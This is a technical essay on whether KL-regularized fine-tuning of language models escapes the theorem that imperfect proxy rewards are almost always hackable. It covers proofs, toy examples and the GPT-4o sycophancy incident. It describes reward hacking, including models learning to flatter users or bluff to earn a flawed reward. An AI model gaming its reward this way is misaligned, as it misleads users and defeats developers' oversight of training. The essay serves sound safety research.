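# Does KL-regularized fine-tuning escape the impossibility of unhackable rewards?

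## Proxy rewards, base policies and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions. The scores seldom measure exactly what the developers want, and a model trained hard enough on an imperfect score may learn to earn it in unintended ways, which researchers call reward hacking. A common precaution is to subtract a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from the one it started as. This is called KL-regularized fine-tuning.

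### Policies and rewards

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that for a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole response. In the standard set-up, a chat model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets one score, which ends the episode, whereas a robot in a textbook problem acts and observes the result many times. The model writes the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probabilities of the successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the response. Training starts from a base policy, also called the reference policy, which is the pretrained or instruction-tuned model.

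The true reward is a number for how well a response does what the designers want. It is often too expensive to use in training. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a physician reviewing a drafted clinical note and a lawyer verifying a legal brief. Developers therefore train on a proxy reward, an imperfect measure that a computer can produce cheaply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program such as a unit test or an answer checker.

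ChatGPT's thumbs-up button shows how a reasonable proxy can go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, so the ratings were probably not the only cause. Before launch, the offline evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model had seemed to like it.

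The usual argument for staying close to the base policy is that a proxy is most trustworthy on the kind of response it was built and checked on, and those responses mostly come from the base policy or something near it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a KL penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. However, a toy model by Dandapanthula and colleagues shows that a proxy can have a low average error on the base policy's responses and still be unsafe to optimize. Suppose the base policy produces bad responses with a small probability ε, and the proxy mistakenly scores them above good ones. The proxy's average error on samples from the base policy is then proportional to ε, so it looks well calibrated, but a policy optimized hard enough against it produces almost nothing but bad responses.

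### KL divergence in nats

The KL divergence of a trained policy π from a base policy π₀ is the expected log ratio of their probabilities, averaged over responses y that the trained policy produces:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ], with y drawn from π.

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Suppose 1% of the base policy's responses to a prompt are flattering and the other 99% are frank, and training changes the split to 50% each. The log ratio of trained to base probability is ln(0.50/0.01) = 3.91 for flattery and ln(0.50/0.99) = −0.68 for frankness. The divergence is the average of these log ratios under the trained policy, 0.5 × 3.91 + 0.5 × (−0.68), or about 1.61 nats.

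Making flattery certain would give a KL divergence of ln(100), about 4.61 nats, while eliminating it would give only 0.01. The divergence is therefore much larger for adopting a behaviour that the base policy rarely shows than for dropping it. KL divergence is also not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one, because exchanging the two policies in the example changes it from 1.61 nats to 0.64.

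The KL divergence between two policies on whole responses is the expected sum of their divergences at each token (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*), so small per-token divergences can add up over a long response. An average of 0.001 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 10,000 tokens, which is enough to make certain a kind of response that the base policy gives about once in 22,000 attempts. In an early experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, the model wrote continuations of 24 tokens and training aimed for a total of 8 nats, or a third of a nat per token. The totals are similar, but the per-token rates differ by a factor of more than 300, so a KL figure means little unless the reader knows whether it is a total or a per-token rate and how long the responses were.

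A per-token KL figure also averages over tokens where training changes the model's predictions by very different amounts. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions of it trained with RLVR, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of KL. On competition mathematics problems, the base and trained models gave almost identical next-token probabilities at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Replacing a few of the trained model's token choices at the remaining positions with the base model's was enough to return its accuracy to the base level.

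### The penalized objective, and other ways of staying close

KL-regularized fine-tuning looks for the policy that maximizes

E[proxy reward] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where both terms are averages over the prompts in the training set. The KL coefficient β sets the price of a nat in units of reward. Return to the flattery example and let the proxy reward be 1 for flattery and 0 for frankness. Moving from 1% to 50% flattery raises the expected proxy reward by 0.49. At β = 0.1 the move costs 0.16, so it pays. At β = 1 it costs 1.61 and does not. A larger β thus holds the model closer to its starting point. (Some papers, including that of Dandapanthula and colleagues, use β for the inverse of this coefficient, so that a larger β means a looser hold.) The objective has an exact optimum, which is the base policy reweighted according to the proxy reward.

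Ziegler and colleagues applied this penalty to the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2, and it became standard. Lambert writes that it is still the most popular form of regularization in RLHF in 2026, though *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes leave it out.

A KL penalty with a fixed coefficient β discourages divergence from the base model but does not cap it. At β = 0.1, a response that earns five extra points of proxy reward can offset the penalty on up to 50 nats of divergence, and one that earns fifty extra points can offset the penalty on up to 500. A run's final KL depends on how much extra proxy reward is available, and partly on chance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KL values. For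 some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when it was below.

A hard limit instead allows exactly the policies whose KL divergence from the base policy is at most a chosen number. These policies form a KL ball, and the number is called the KL budget. Practitioners also use "KL budget" for the divergence a run actually reaches. In the flattery example, a budget of 1.61 nats allows every rate of flattery from zero to 50%.

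Developers can also stop training early. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated KL as a resource that training consumes. They found that it grew steadily over a run, so stopping sooner left the model closer to its base. In their experiments, a KL penalty affected the stand-in for true reward much as early stopping did, though they warned that this might depend on the training settings. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that provably halts training before further optimization starts to lower the true reward. Their proof concerns small, fully specified environments. A developer who stops after a convenient number of steps has neither that guarantee nor any particular bound on KL.

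The penalty applied by the training code may also differ from the one in the formula. Training software estimates KL from samples, then differentiates to find which way to adjust the model. Tang and Munos showed that differentiating the simplest estimate directly gives an adjustment that averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model. Another popular estimate, treated the same way, penalizes the divergence with the two policies swapped. They found shortcuts like these in widely used open-source projects. A reported β is therefore weaker evidence than a measured KL that the model stayed close to the base policy.

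### When two rewards are hackable

The formal study of reward hacking begins with *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which defines hackability for a pair of rewards over a given set of policies. The rewards are hackable on that set if it contains two policies where the first has a strictly higher expected score than the second under one reward and a strictly lower one under the other. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable, and a change of policy within the set that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward, though it may leave it unchanged.

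Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward lists the points for each clean room, in that order, and the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. At first, the robot's policies are deterministic. Each one fixes which rooms get cleaned, so there are eight policies.

Suppose the owner leaves out the kitchen and uses the proxy [1, 1, 0]. This pair is unhackable. Any rise in the proxy is at least one point, and the kitchen is worth only one point. At worst, the robot gains a room the proxy counts and loses the kitchen, which leaves the true reward unchanged. Now suppose the owner also leaves out the bedroom and uses [1, 0, 0]. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair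 is hackable.

A pair of rewards is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if either reward is trivial or the two are equivalent. A reward is trivial on a set of policies if it gives them all the same score, as [0, 0, 0] does. It never ranks one policy above another, so its ranking cannot be the reverse of another reward's. Two rewards are equivalent on a set if they rank its policies identically, as [1, 1, 1] and [2, 2, 2] do. The pair [1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 0] is unhackable even though neither reward is trivial and the two are not equivalent. The proxy gives "attic only" and "attic and kitchen" the same score and the true reward does not, but the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders. An imperfect proxy that is safe to optimize would have to be related to the true reward in this way.

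Whether a proxy is hackable depends on the set of policies. If the robot can randomize, the safe proxy [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable. A policy that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. Shrinking the set can make a proxy unhackable. Suppose the robot again acts deterministically and always cleans the rooms in order, attic first, then bedroom, then kitchen, so it chooses only where to stop. On those four policies even the crude proxy [1, 0, 0] is unhackable, because stopping later never lowers either score.

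Language models choose their outputs at random, like the robot once it rolls dice. Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackable pairs of the interesting kind do not exist on the set of all stochastic policies, or on many smaller sets. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) informally describes the condition as the policy set being "sufficiently large". Fine-tuning, however, starts at a capable base policy and explores only a neighbourhood of it, and Skalse and colleagues concluded that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting either the available policies or the optimization. Is a neighbourhood defined by KL divergence large enough for the theorem to apply, or is it more like the robot's four policies? And if the theorem does apply, how much does that matter? Hackability requires only that a bad pair of policies exist somewhere in the set. Training may never move from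 the better policy to the worse, and the loss of true reward if it did could be small or large. When Karwowski and colleagues optimized imperfect proxies under increasing pressure in small artificial environments, the true reward finished below its peak in 19.3% of the experiments.

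## The theorem that almost no proxy reward is unhackable

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it. An open set of policies is one in which every policy can change a little in every direction without leaving the set. So on any set that contains one, an unhackable proxy must either give all policies the same score, which makes it useless for training, or rank every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does. (The paper's abstract mentions only constant rewards and leaves out the equivalent case.)

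The policies that give every action a positive probability form an open set within the set of all stochastic policies. For example, if a model gives each of three responses at least a 1% chance, moving half a percentage point from any one to another leaves all three with a positive chance. The theorem therefore applies to the set of all policies (Corollary 1 in the paper).

Suppose a model can answer a question excellently, adequately or poorly, for true rewards of 10, 6 and 0. The proxy is a checker that gives 1 to the excellent and adequate answers and 0 to the poor one. The checker never scores a worse answer above a better one. But a policy that answers excellently 90% of the time and poorly 10% of the time has an expected true reward of 9 and an expected proxy reward of 0.9, while a policy that always answers adequately has expected rewards of 6 and 1. Switching from the first policy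 to the second therefore raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward by a third.

In general, one function can ignore distinctions that another makes without ever putting two inputs in the opposite order. Joar Skalse gives the example of ReLU and tanh in a later summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, while tanh always rises. ReLU therefore treats all negative numbers alike, but the two functions never put a pair of numbers in opposite orders. Rewards behave differently because a policy's score is an average over outcomes, which depends on the sizes of the differences between outcomes as well as on their order.

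### Visit counts

The proofs describe each policy by its visit counts. In an environment with several steps, the policy takes an action in the current state, the environment moves to a new state, and the process repeats. The visit count of a state and an action is the expected number of times that the policy takes that action in that state. A visit at step t counts as γ^t of a visit, where γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight:

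F(s, a) = Σ γ^t × P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t), summed over all steps t.

A policy's expected total reward J is then the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the visit count:

J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a).

A policy's score is calculated like a shopping bill, with visit counts as quantities and rewards as prices. The score is therefore linear in the visit counts. If one policy's visit counts lie halfway between those of two others, its score lies halfway between theirs, whatever the reward.

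For a language model that writes one response and gets one score, the visit count of a response is its probability multiplied by how often the prompt comes up. With a single prompt, the gamble above has visit counts of 0.9, 0 and 0.1, and its true reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Because expected reward is linear in a language model's response probabilities, two non-trivial rewards rank all stochastic policies identically only if one is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model could therefore rank every response correctly and still be hackable, because the relative sizes of the gaps between its rewards are wrong.

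### Mixing the best and the worst policy

Skalse and colleagues first prove the result for non-stationary policies, which can depend on the whole history, whereas stationary policies depend only on the current state. If two nontrivial rewards are unhackable, some policy maximizes both. Among the policies with the highest true reward, a policy with the highest proxy reward does this. Any policy with a higher proxy reward would have a lower true reward, which would make the pair hackable. By the same reasoning, some policy minimizes both rewards.

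Now consider a mixture policy that tosses a biased coin once, at the start, and follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both expected rewards increase linearly from their minimum to their maximum. For any policy π, exactly one mixture has the same true reward as π, at λ = α, and exactly one has the same proxy reward, at λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ halfway between α and β scores higher than π on one reward and lower on the other, so the rewards are hackable. Unhackable rewards must therefore have α = β for every policy. Since policies with higher α have higher true reward and policies with higher β have higher proxy reward, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

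The cleaning robot with true reward [1, 1, 1] and proxy reward [1, 1, 0] is an example. Cleaning everything is best on both rewards, scoring 3 and 2, and cleaning nothing is worst on both. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on each, which is a third of the way from worst to best on the true reward and halfway on the proxy, so α = 1/3 and β = 1/2. The mixture cleans everything with probability 5/12, halfway between α and β, and otherwise cleans nothing. It scores 1.25 on the true reward and 0.83 on the proxy, so it is better than cleaning only the attic on the true reward but worse on the proxy.

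This argument does not carry over to stationary policies in general, because mixing two policies' action probabilities differs from choosing one of the policies at random and following it throughout. In a hallway, for example, an agent that tosses a coin once and then always goes left or always goes right will reach one of the ends. A stationary agent responds only to its current position, so it has to toss the coin again at every step, and it wanders back and forth.

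Language models do not have this problem, because the state is the whole text so far and a model can produce any distribution over responses token by token, including a mixture of two other policies' responses. The coin-toss proof is therefore enough for language models when the policies are unrestricted. But that proof needs a policy set that contains the mixtures of its best and worst policies, while Theorem 1 requires only that the policy set contain an open set.

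### Why a small open patch is enough

The general proof is easiest to picture for the model with three possible answers. Its policies form a triangle, with the policies that always answer excellently, always adequately and always poorly at the corners. Because expected reward is linear, policies that score the same on a given reward lie on a straight line, and the lines for different scores are parallel. One such contour of the true reward runs from the "always adequate" corner to the policy that answers excellently 60% of the time and poorly 40%, since both score 6. The checker's contours run in a different direction, parallel to the edge between "excellent" and "adequate", because only the rate of poor answers affects its score.

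Where a contour of one reward crosses a contour of the other, they divide the surrounding area into four wedges. In two of these, one reward is higher than at the crossing point and the other is lower. Any open patch around the crossing, however small, contains policies from all four wedges, so the rewards are hackable. The contours cross unless they are parallel. If they are parallel, the rewards either increase in the same direction, which makes them equivalent, or in opposite directions, which makes them hackable everywhere.

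For environments with many steps, Skalse and colleagues show that an open set of policies corresponds to an open set of visit counts. This needs proof because visit counts depend on action probabilities in a complicated way. The proof relies on the correspondence running in both directions. If a policy visits every state, dividing each action's visit count by the total for its state recovers the policy. With |S| states and |A| actions, the space of visit counts has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. Each state contributes |A| − 1 of them because its action probabilities must add up to 1.

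The rest of the proof starts with any two policies in the set that have the same value under the true reward, even if both lie far from the open patch.

1. Draw a scaled-down copy of the pair inside the patch, with the same direction between the two points but a much shorter distance. By linearity, the copies also tie on the true reward.
2. Inside the patch, the contours of the two rewards must coincide, or nearby policies would make the rewards hackable. The copies therefore tie on the proxy too.
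3. By linearity again, the original two policies tie on the proxy.

Two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable with respect to each other therefore have exactly the same ties. They also never rank two policies in opposite orders, so they are equivalent on the whole set.

The argument also shows that if the two rewards are non-trivial and not equivalent, the patch itself contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. The patch can be arbitrarily small, so these policies may be almost identical, and moving from one to the other may lose very little.

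### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

Bad pairs can remain even after we exclude absurd policies that no competent training run would produce. Skalse and colleagues' Corollary 2 shows that the theorem still applies under two natural restrictions. The first keeps only ε-suboptimal policies, whose expected reward is within ε of the best available, for any ε above 0. The second keeps only δ-deterministic policies, which in every state give some action a probability of at least δ, for any δ below 1.

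Both sets contain open subsets. If δ = 0.9, a policy that chooses one action 95% of the time and gives every other action some small probability can change slightly in any direction and still choose that action more than 90% of the time. Near-optimal policies can also change slightly and remain near-optimal, because expected reward changes smoothly with the probabilities. Skalse and colleagues' intuition is that the theorem covers any set of policies that has volume.

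A proxy can be hackable on a set of policies with volume, though, even if every policy in the set behaves very well. Suppose a developer could restrict training to policies within ε of the best possible *true* reward. By Theorem 1, every proxy that was neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward would still be hackable on that set. But switching from one policy in the set to another could lower the true reward by at most ε, which would not matter if ε were small.

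### Sets without volume

The impossibility result does not hold for finite sets of policies, which have no volume. Skalse and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that for any true reward, a finite set of policies admits a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, which is why the robot could safely ignore the kitchen when it did not randomize.

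The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. Along the way, some policies must tie before their ranking reverses. At the first tie, the proxy scores two policies equally that the true reward ranks differently, but it doesn't reverse the ranking of any pair. For example, three policies that always answer excellently, adequately or poorly might have true rewards of 10, 6 and 0. If we raise the score of the adequate answer, the ranking stays the same until that score reaches 10 and ties with the excellent answer. The proxy is then the pass-or-fail checker multiplied by ten. It is unhackable on these three policies, but any further increase makes it hackable.

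*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that the theorem needs one more condition: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. Suppose a model can only flatter or be frank, and consider the policies that flatter 0%, 50% and 100% of the time. The expected score is linear in the rate of flattery, so every reward ranks the three policies in order of flattery, in the reverse order, or all equal. Any two non-trivial rewards are therefore either equivalent or hackable. The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. Two points always lie on a line, so every set of exactly two such policies is a counterexample. The original proof wrongly assumes that two policies can be made to tie without making all of them tie. The paper calls this a minor oversight that leaves the main conclusions of the earlier work intact.

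Even on finite sets, a simplified reward can be unsafe. In another version of the robot example, the true values of the three rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the owner rewards each room equally. This works for a deterministic robot because cleaning more rooms is always better. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, it is worth more than the other two rooms together, and the equal reward wrongly favours cleaning those two over cleaning only the kitchen.

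On an infinite set of policies without volume, a proxy can be either hackable or unhackable. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with three policies, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 3, 2 and 0 and whose proxy rewards are 3, 2 and 2. The proxy is unhackable on the set containing A and all mixtures of B and C, because every mixture scores 2 on the proxy and at most 2 on the true reward, while A scores 3 on both. A second set consists of two line segments, the mixtures of A with B and the mixtures of A with C. There, an even mixture of A and C has a true reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 2.5, while a mixture of 10% A and 90% B scores 2.1 on both. The proxy is hackable on this set because the two rewards rank these mixtures in opposite orders.

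Strictly speaking, a language model can represent only finitely many policies, because a computer stores its weights with limited precision. But in *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse doubts that the finite result will help developers much in practice, because the unhackable proxy it provides is essentially the true reward with a small change. When the set contains a vast number of closely packed policies, even a very small change can reverse the ranking of some pair, so a developer who could specify an accurate enough proxy would hardly need one.

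### A proof from gradients

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also contains a different proof of Theorem 1. The paper is mainly about agents that have the right reward but plan with an inaccurate model of how the environment responds to their actions. Expected reward is not linear in the environment's response probabilities, so the argument from straight contours fails for model errors. The new proof uses gradients instead and covers both reward errors and model errors.

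The gradient of expected reward at a policy is the direction in which small changes to the action probabilities increase expected reward fastest. If the gradients of the true and proxy rewards point in different directions, some direction of change raises one reward and lowers the other. A small step forwards in that direction and a small step backwards produce two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders.

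The remaining possibility is that the gradients point the same way throughout an open patch. The paper proves that the rewards are then equivalent on the whole set of policies. This holds because expected reward is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the values of such a function on an open patch determine its values everywhere else.

Suppose a policy gives each of the three answers some of the time. An example of such a step is to shift two percentage points of probability from the excellent answer, and one from the poor answer, to the adequate answer. This raises the pass-or-fail checker's expected score by 0.01 and lowers the expected true reward by 0.02.

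But training doesn't have to take that step. Plain gradient ascent on the checker's score moves probability from the poor answer to the other two in equal amounts, which raises the true reward. In general, a small step along the proxy's gradient lowers the true reward only if the angle between that gradient and the true reward's gradient is more than 90 degrees. For the checker, the angle is about 23 degrees. The theorem has a much weaker condition, since it guarantees that a harmful direction exists whenever the angle isn't zero.

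### Hackable does not mean hacked

Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "strict, arguably too strict", and add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. They chose it to avoid assuming anything about the route training takes. Researchers understand the optimization of large neural networks poorly, and its results vary from run to run. Better optimization can also change behaviour abruptly. In one case they cite, better-tuned training led a simulated running robot to cartwheel, and its performance improved so much that it broke the simulator. An unhackable proxy would be safe against such surprises.

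A drawback of the definition is that it counts pairs of policies that hardly matter. It is symmetric, so a behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward counts against a proxy as much as one with a high proxy reward and a low true reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a solution to climate change, so it matters little that the dishwashing reward would undervalue one. But they do worry about simple behaviours of this kind, which a model might learn early in training, when its true reward is rising and its developers are coming to trust the proxy, and then abandon as optimization continues.

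Requiring the proxy reward to increase at every step does not remove the symmetry. A sequence of two policies, ordered from lower to higher proxy reward, already meets that requirement, so the revised definition is equivalent to the original. A more useful revision would account for how likely training is to encounter each policy, or how much true reward could be lost. Skalse and colleagues suggest both, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also lists the all-or-nothing definition among its limitations.

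Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue more broadly that theoretical work on misspecified objectives typically does not separate suboptimal outcomes from catastrophic ones. They propose comparing an agent's performance with the value that people would get if nobody deployed the agent. By that standard, a developer learns little from finding out that a proxy is hackable, because the two policies it ranks in the wrong order may both be far better than having no agent, or both far worse.

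Experiments also suggest that hackability is a poor predictor of hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who hand-built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. An imperfect proxy is almost certain to be hackable in the formal sense, so the definition does not explain why hacking did not occur in the other four.

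Part of the explanation may be which errors a proxy makes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts a proxy's errors by their effect on policy-gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts the model's probabilities to raise the expected proxy reward. If a bad response gets a higher proxy reward than the truly best response, maximizing the proxy can lead to reward hacking. If the bad response's proxy reward is above the model's current average but below that of the best response, training may stall near the bad response for a while, slowing the improvement in true reward. How much harm an error does therefore depends partly on how good the model already is.

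A badly hackable proxy may also need little repair. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on a hand-written proxy and collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a safe reference policy. They use these preferences to correct mainly the steps that the proxy rewards too highly, then repeat the process. On benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking, their method consistently matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch. They observe that correcting a few steps can be enough to recover the best behaviour, even when the original proxy leads to very poor behaviour. By Theorem 1, the repaired proxy will usually still be hackable on the set of all policies.

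Optimizing a proxy is still not safe by default. Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward for a narrow task will invariably be hackable with respect to people's broader values, so a designer cannot rely on the task's narrowness to make an agent safe. In their view, the alternative to limiting the policies or the optimization is to stop optimizing rewards and use something like imitation learning. They also recommend treating a learned reward as a tool for producing a policy in a controlled setting, and validating that policy before deploying it. A KL limit restricts the available policies, but under Theorem 1 a restriction does not make an imperfect proxy unhackable if it leaves even one small open set of policies.

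## Why a KL ball around a pretrained model does not escape the theorem

A KL ball of any positive radius around an ordinary language model contains an open set of policies, so Theorem 1 applies inside it. The argument has four steps.

1. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Exponentials are never zero, so every token has a positive probability, and so does every response up to the maximum length.
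2. Because no response has a base probability of zero, the KL divergence from the base policy is finite for every policy. It is also continuous, which means that small changes in a policy's probabilities cause only small changes in its divergence. At the base policy it is zero.
3. Small enough changes to the base policy therefore stay within any positive limit. If no response's probability changes by more than 10% of its base value, for example, the divergence is at most 0.01 nats. In general, relative changes of up to r cost at most r² nats.
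4. The policies whose relative changes are all smaller than r form an open set, because each still has room to move a little in every direction. A KL ball of radius r² contains all of them.

In this argument, a prompt is the state and a whole response is a single action. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) defines states and actions the same way when it applies the definition of hackability to language models.

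This is a short consequence of Theorem 1. Joar Skalse came close to stating it in 2025, when *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* listed policies "sufficiently close to a given base policy" among the policy sets that fall under the theorem. Skalse means closeness in the ordinary geometric sense and does not mention KL divergence, but the continuity in step 2 extends the claim to KL balls.

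The radius of the KL ball does not affect whether a proxy is hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows, with a gradient proof, that non-trivial rewards that agree on an open set of policies agree on all policies. So a proxy that is hackable anywhere in the space of all policies is also hackable inside every KL ball around any base policy that gives all responses a positive probability.

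Most of those positive probabilities are minuscule, though *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) gives a reason to take some of them seriously. A model trained to imitate a trusted demonstrator will meet unfamiliar situations, where its training data are not enough to rule out actions that the demonstrator would never take. A well-calibrated imitator has to assign such actions meaningful probability, which reinforcement learning can then amplify.

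### A hackable step that costs 0.0003 nats

Suppose a model can answer a question correctly, admit that it does not know, or bluff. The true rewards for these responses are 2, 1 and 0. The proxy is a reward model that overrates confidence, and its scores are 2, 0 and 1. The base policy gives each response a third of the time, so its expected reward is 1 under both the true reward and the proxy.

Now move one percentage point of probability from admissions to bluffs. The correct answer's probability does not change, so the KL divergence is

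0.3233 × ln(0.97) + 0.3433 × ln(1.03) ≈ 0.0003 nats.

The expected proxy reward rises from 1 to 1.01, and the expected true reward falls from 1 to 0.99. A tighter limit still allows a smaller step of the same kind. Moving a probability of δ from admissions to bluffs produces a KL divergence of about 3δ² nats, so a KL ball with a radius of one millionth of a nat allows a step of 0.0005.

Most developers use a KL penalty instead of a hard limit. Theorem 1 does not cover the penalized objective, because the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities and is not a reward for particular responses. But the same step adds δ to the expected proxy reward and about 3βδ² to the penalty, so it raises the penalized objective whenever δ is less than 1/(3β). Even at β = 100, moving a probability of 0.001 adds 0.001 to the expected proxy reward and only 0.0003 to the penalty. KL divergence is flat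 at the base policy, so for any β, a small enough step away adds very little to the penalty.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models, shows that at the exact optimum of the penalized objective, two outputs with the same base probability have final probabilities in the ratio exp(d/β), where d is the difference between their proxy rewards. The ratio does not depend on their true rewards. At β = 1, the optimal policy in the example therefore bluffs 2.7 times as often as it admits ignorance. At β = 10 the ratio falls to 1.1, but no finite β brings it down to 1.

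### Responses with zero probability

Some sampling software sets small probabilities to zero. For example, top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each position. Developers can also block particular tokens. If the base policy gives a response zero probability, any policy that can produce that response has infinite KL divergence from the base policy and lies outside the ball.

This removes dimensions from the set of policies, but the argument above applies unchanged to the responses that remain. The ball has volume in the smaller space even though it has none in the original, just as a disc on the floor has area but no volume.

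Removing responses can still help if it happens to remove the ones that the proxy misranks. In the example, suppose the software blocks bluffs. The proxy and the true reward both rank a correct answer above an admission, so they are equivalent when only those two responses are left. If the software blocks the correct answer instead, the proxy and the true reward rank the remaining two responses in opposite orders, and every increase in the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

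With three or more responses, the proxy also has to get the relative sizes of the reward gaps right. Truncation leaves far more than three responses. If it allows two tokens at each of 100 positions, a model can still produce 2^100 responses, or about 10^30.

Limiting how many different responses each trained policy may use does not help either. The pass-or-fail checker wrongly ranks a policy that always answers adequately above one that usually gives an excellent answer and occasionally a poor one. Neither policy uses more than two responses, so a limit of two would still allow both.

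### Finite precision

Because its weights have limited precision, a network can represent only finitely many policies, though the number is very large (a billion 16-bit weights have 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings). The corrected version of Theorem 2 therefore guarantees an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

The theorem does not imply that developers are using that proxy. The proxy that overrates bluffs is still hackable on any finite set that contains the base policy and the policy one percentage point away from it.

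Suppose response probabilities come in steps of one millionth, and the proxy scores correct answers and bluffs perfectly but gives an admission 1 + η instead of 1. When the model switches between two policies, the proxy's error in the change in expected reward is η times the change in the rate of admissions. That rate can change by at most 1, so the error is at most η. The true rewards are whole numbers, so if two policies have different expected true rewards, the gap is at least one millionth. The proxy is therefore unhackable if η is at most one millionth, and almost any larger η makes it hackable.

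In this calculation, a KL limit helps a little. Within 0.0003 nats of the base policy, the rate of admissions varies by only about 0.023, so the proxy's error can be about 43 times larger than without the limit, or about 0.00004 points on a two-point scale. No reward model trained on human ratings is likely to be that accurate.

Developers can also make the policy set finite by using greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most likely token. This makes the policy deterministic, and the pass-or-fail checker is then safe on a single question.

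But a policy's expected reward is also an average over prompts, so the problem recurs when there are many prompts. Suppose there are ten equally common questions, with true rewards of 10, 6 and 0 for excellent, adequate and poor answers as before. A model that answers nine excellently and one poorly averages 9 in true reward and 0.9 in proxy reward. A model that answers all ten adequately averages 6 in true reward and 1 in proxy reward. Both models are deterministic, yet the checker gives the worse one a higher average reward.

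### Fewer weights than contexts

A more serious gap in the argument is that a network cannot represent every policy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible three-token texts, which is a thousand for every weight in a trillion-parameter model. The network has to predict a next token after each of these texts and after every longer one, so its weights cannot set all those predictions independently. The policies it can represent form a thin surface in the space of all policies. It contains no open set, so Theorem 1 as stated does not apply to it, inside a KL ball or anywhere else.

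The gradient argument still works, though. Let g be the gradient of the expected true reward with respect to the weights, and let h be the gradient of the expected proxy reward. Suppose that both are nonzero and that neither is a positive multiple of the other. Then the direction

v = h/|h| − g/|g|

raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. (If the angle between g and h is φ, the slope of the proxy reward along v is |h|(1 − cos φ), and the slope of the true reward is −|g|(1 − cos φ).) A small enough step along v costs as little KL divergence as one likes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the corresponding lemma for steps in action probabilities, but the proof needs only two smooth functions and the freedom to move a little in any direction. Weights have that freedom, apart from rounding.

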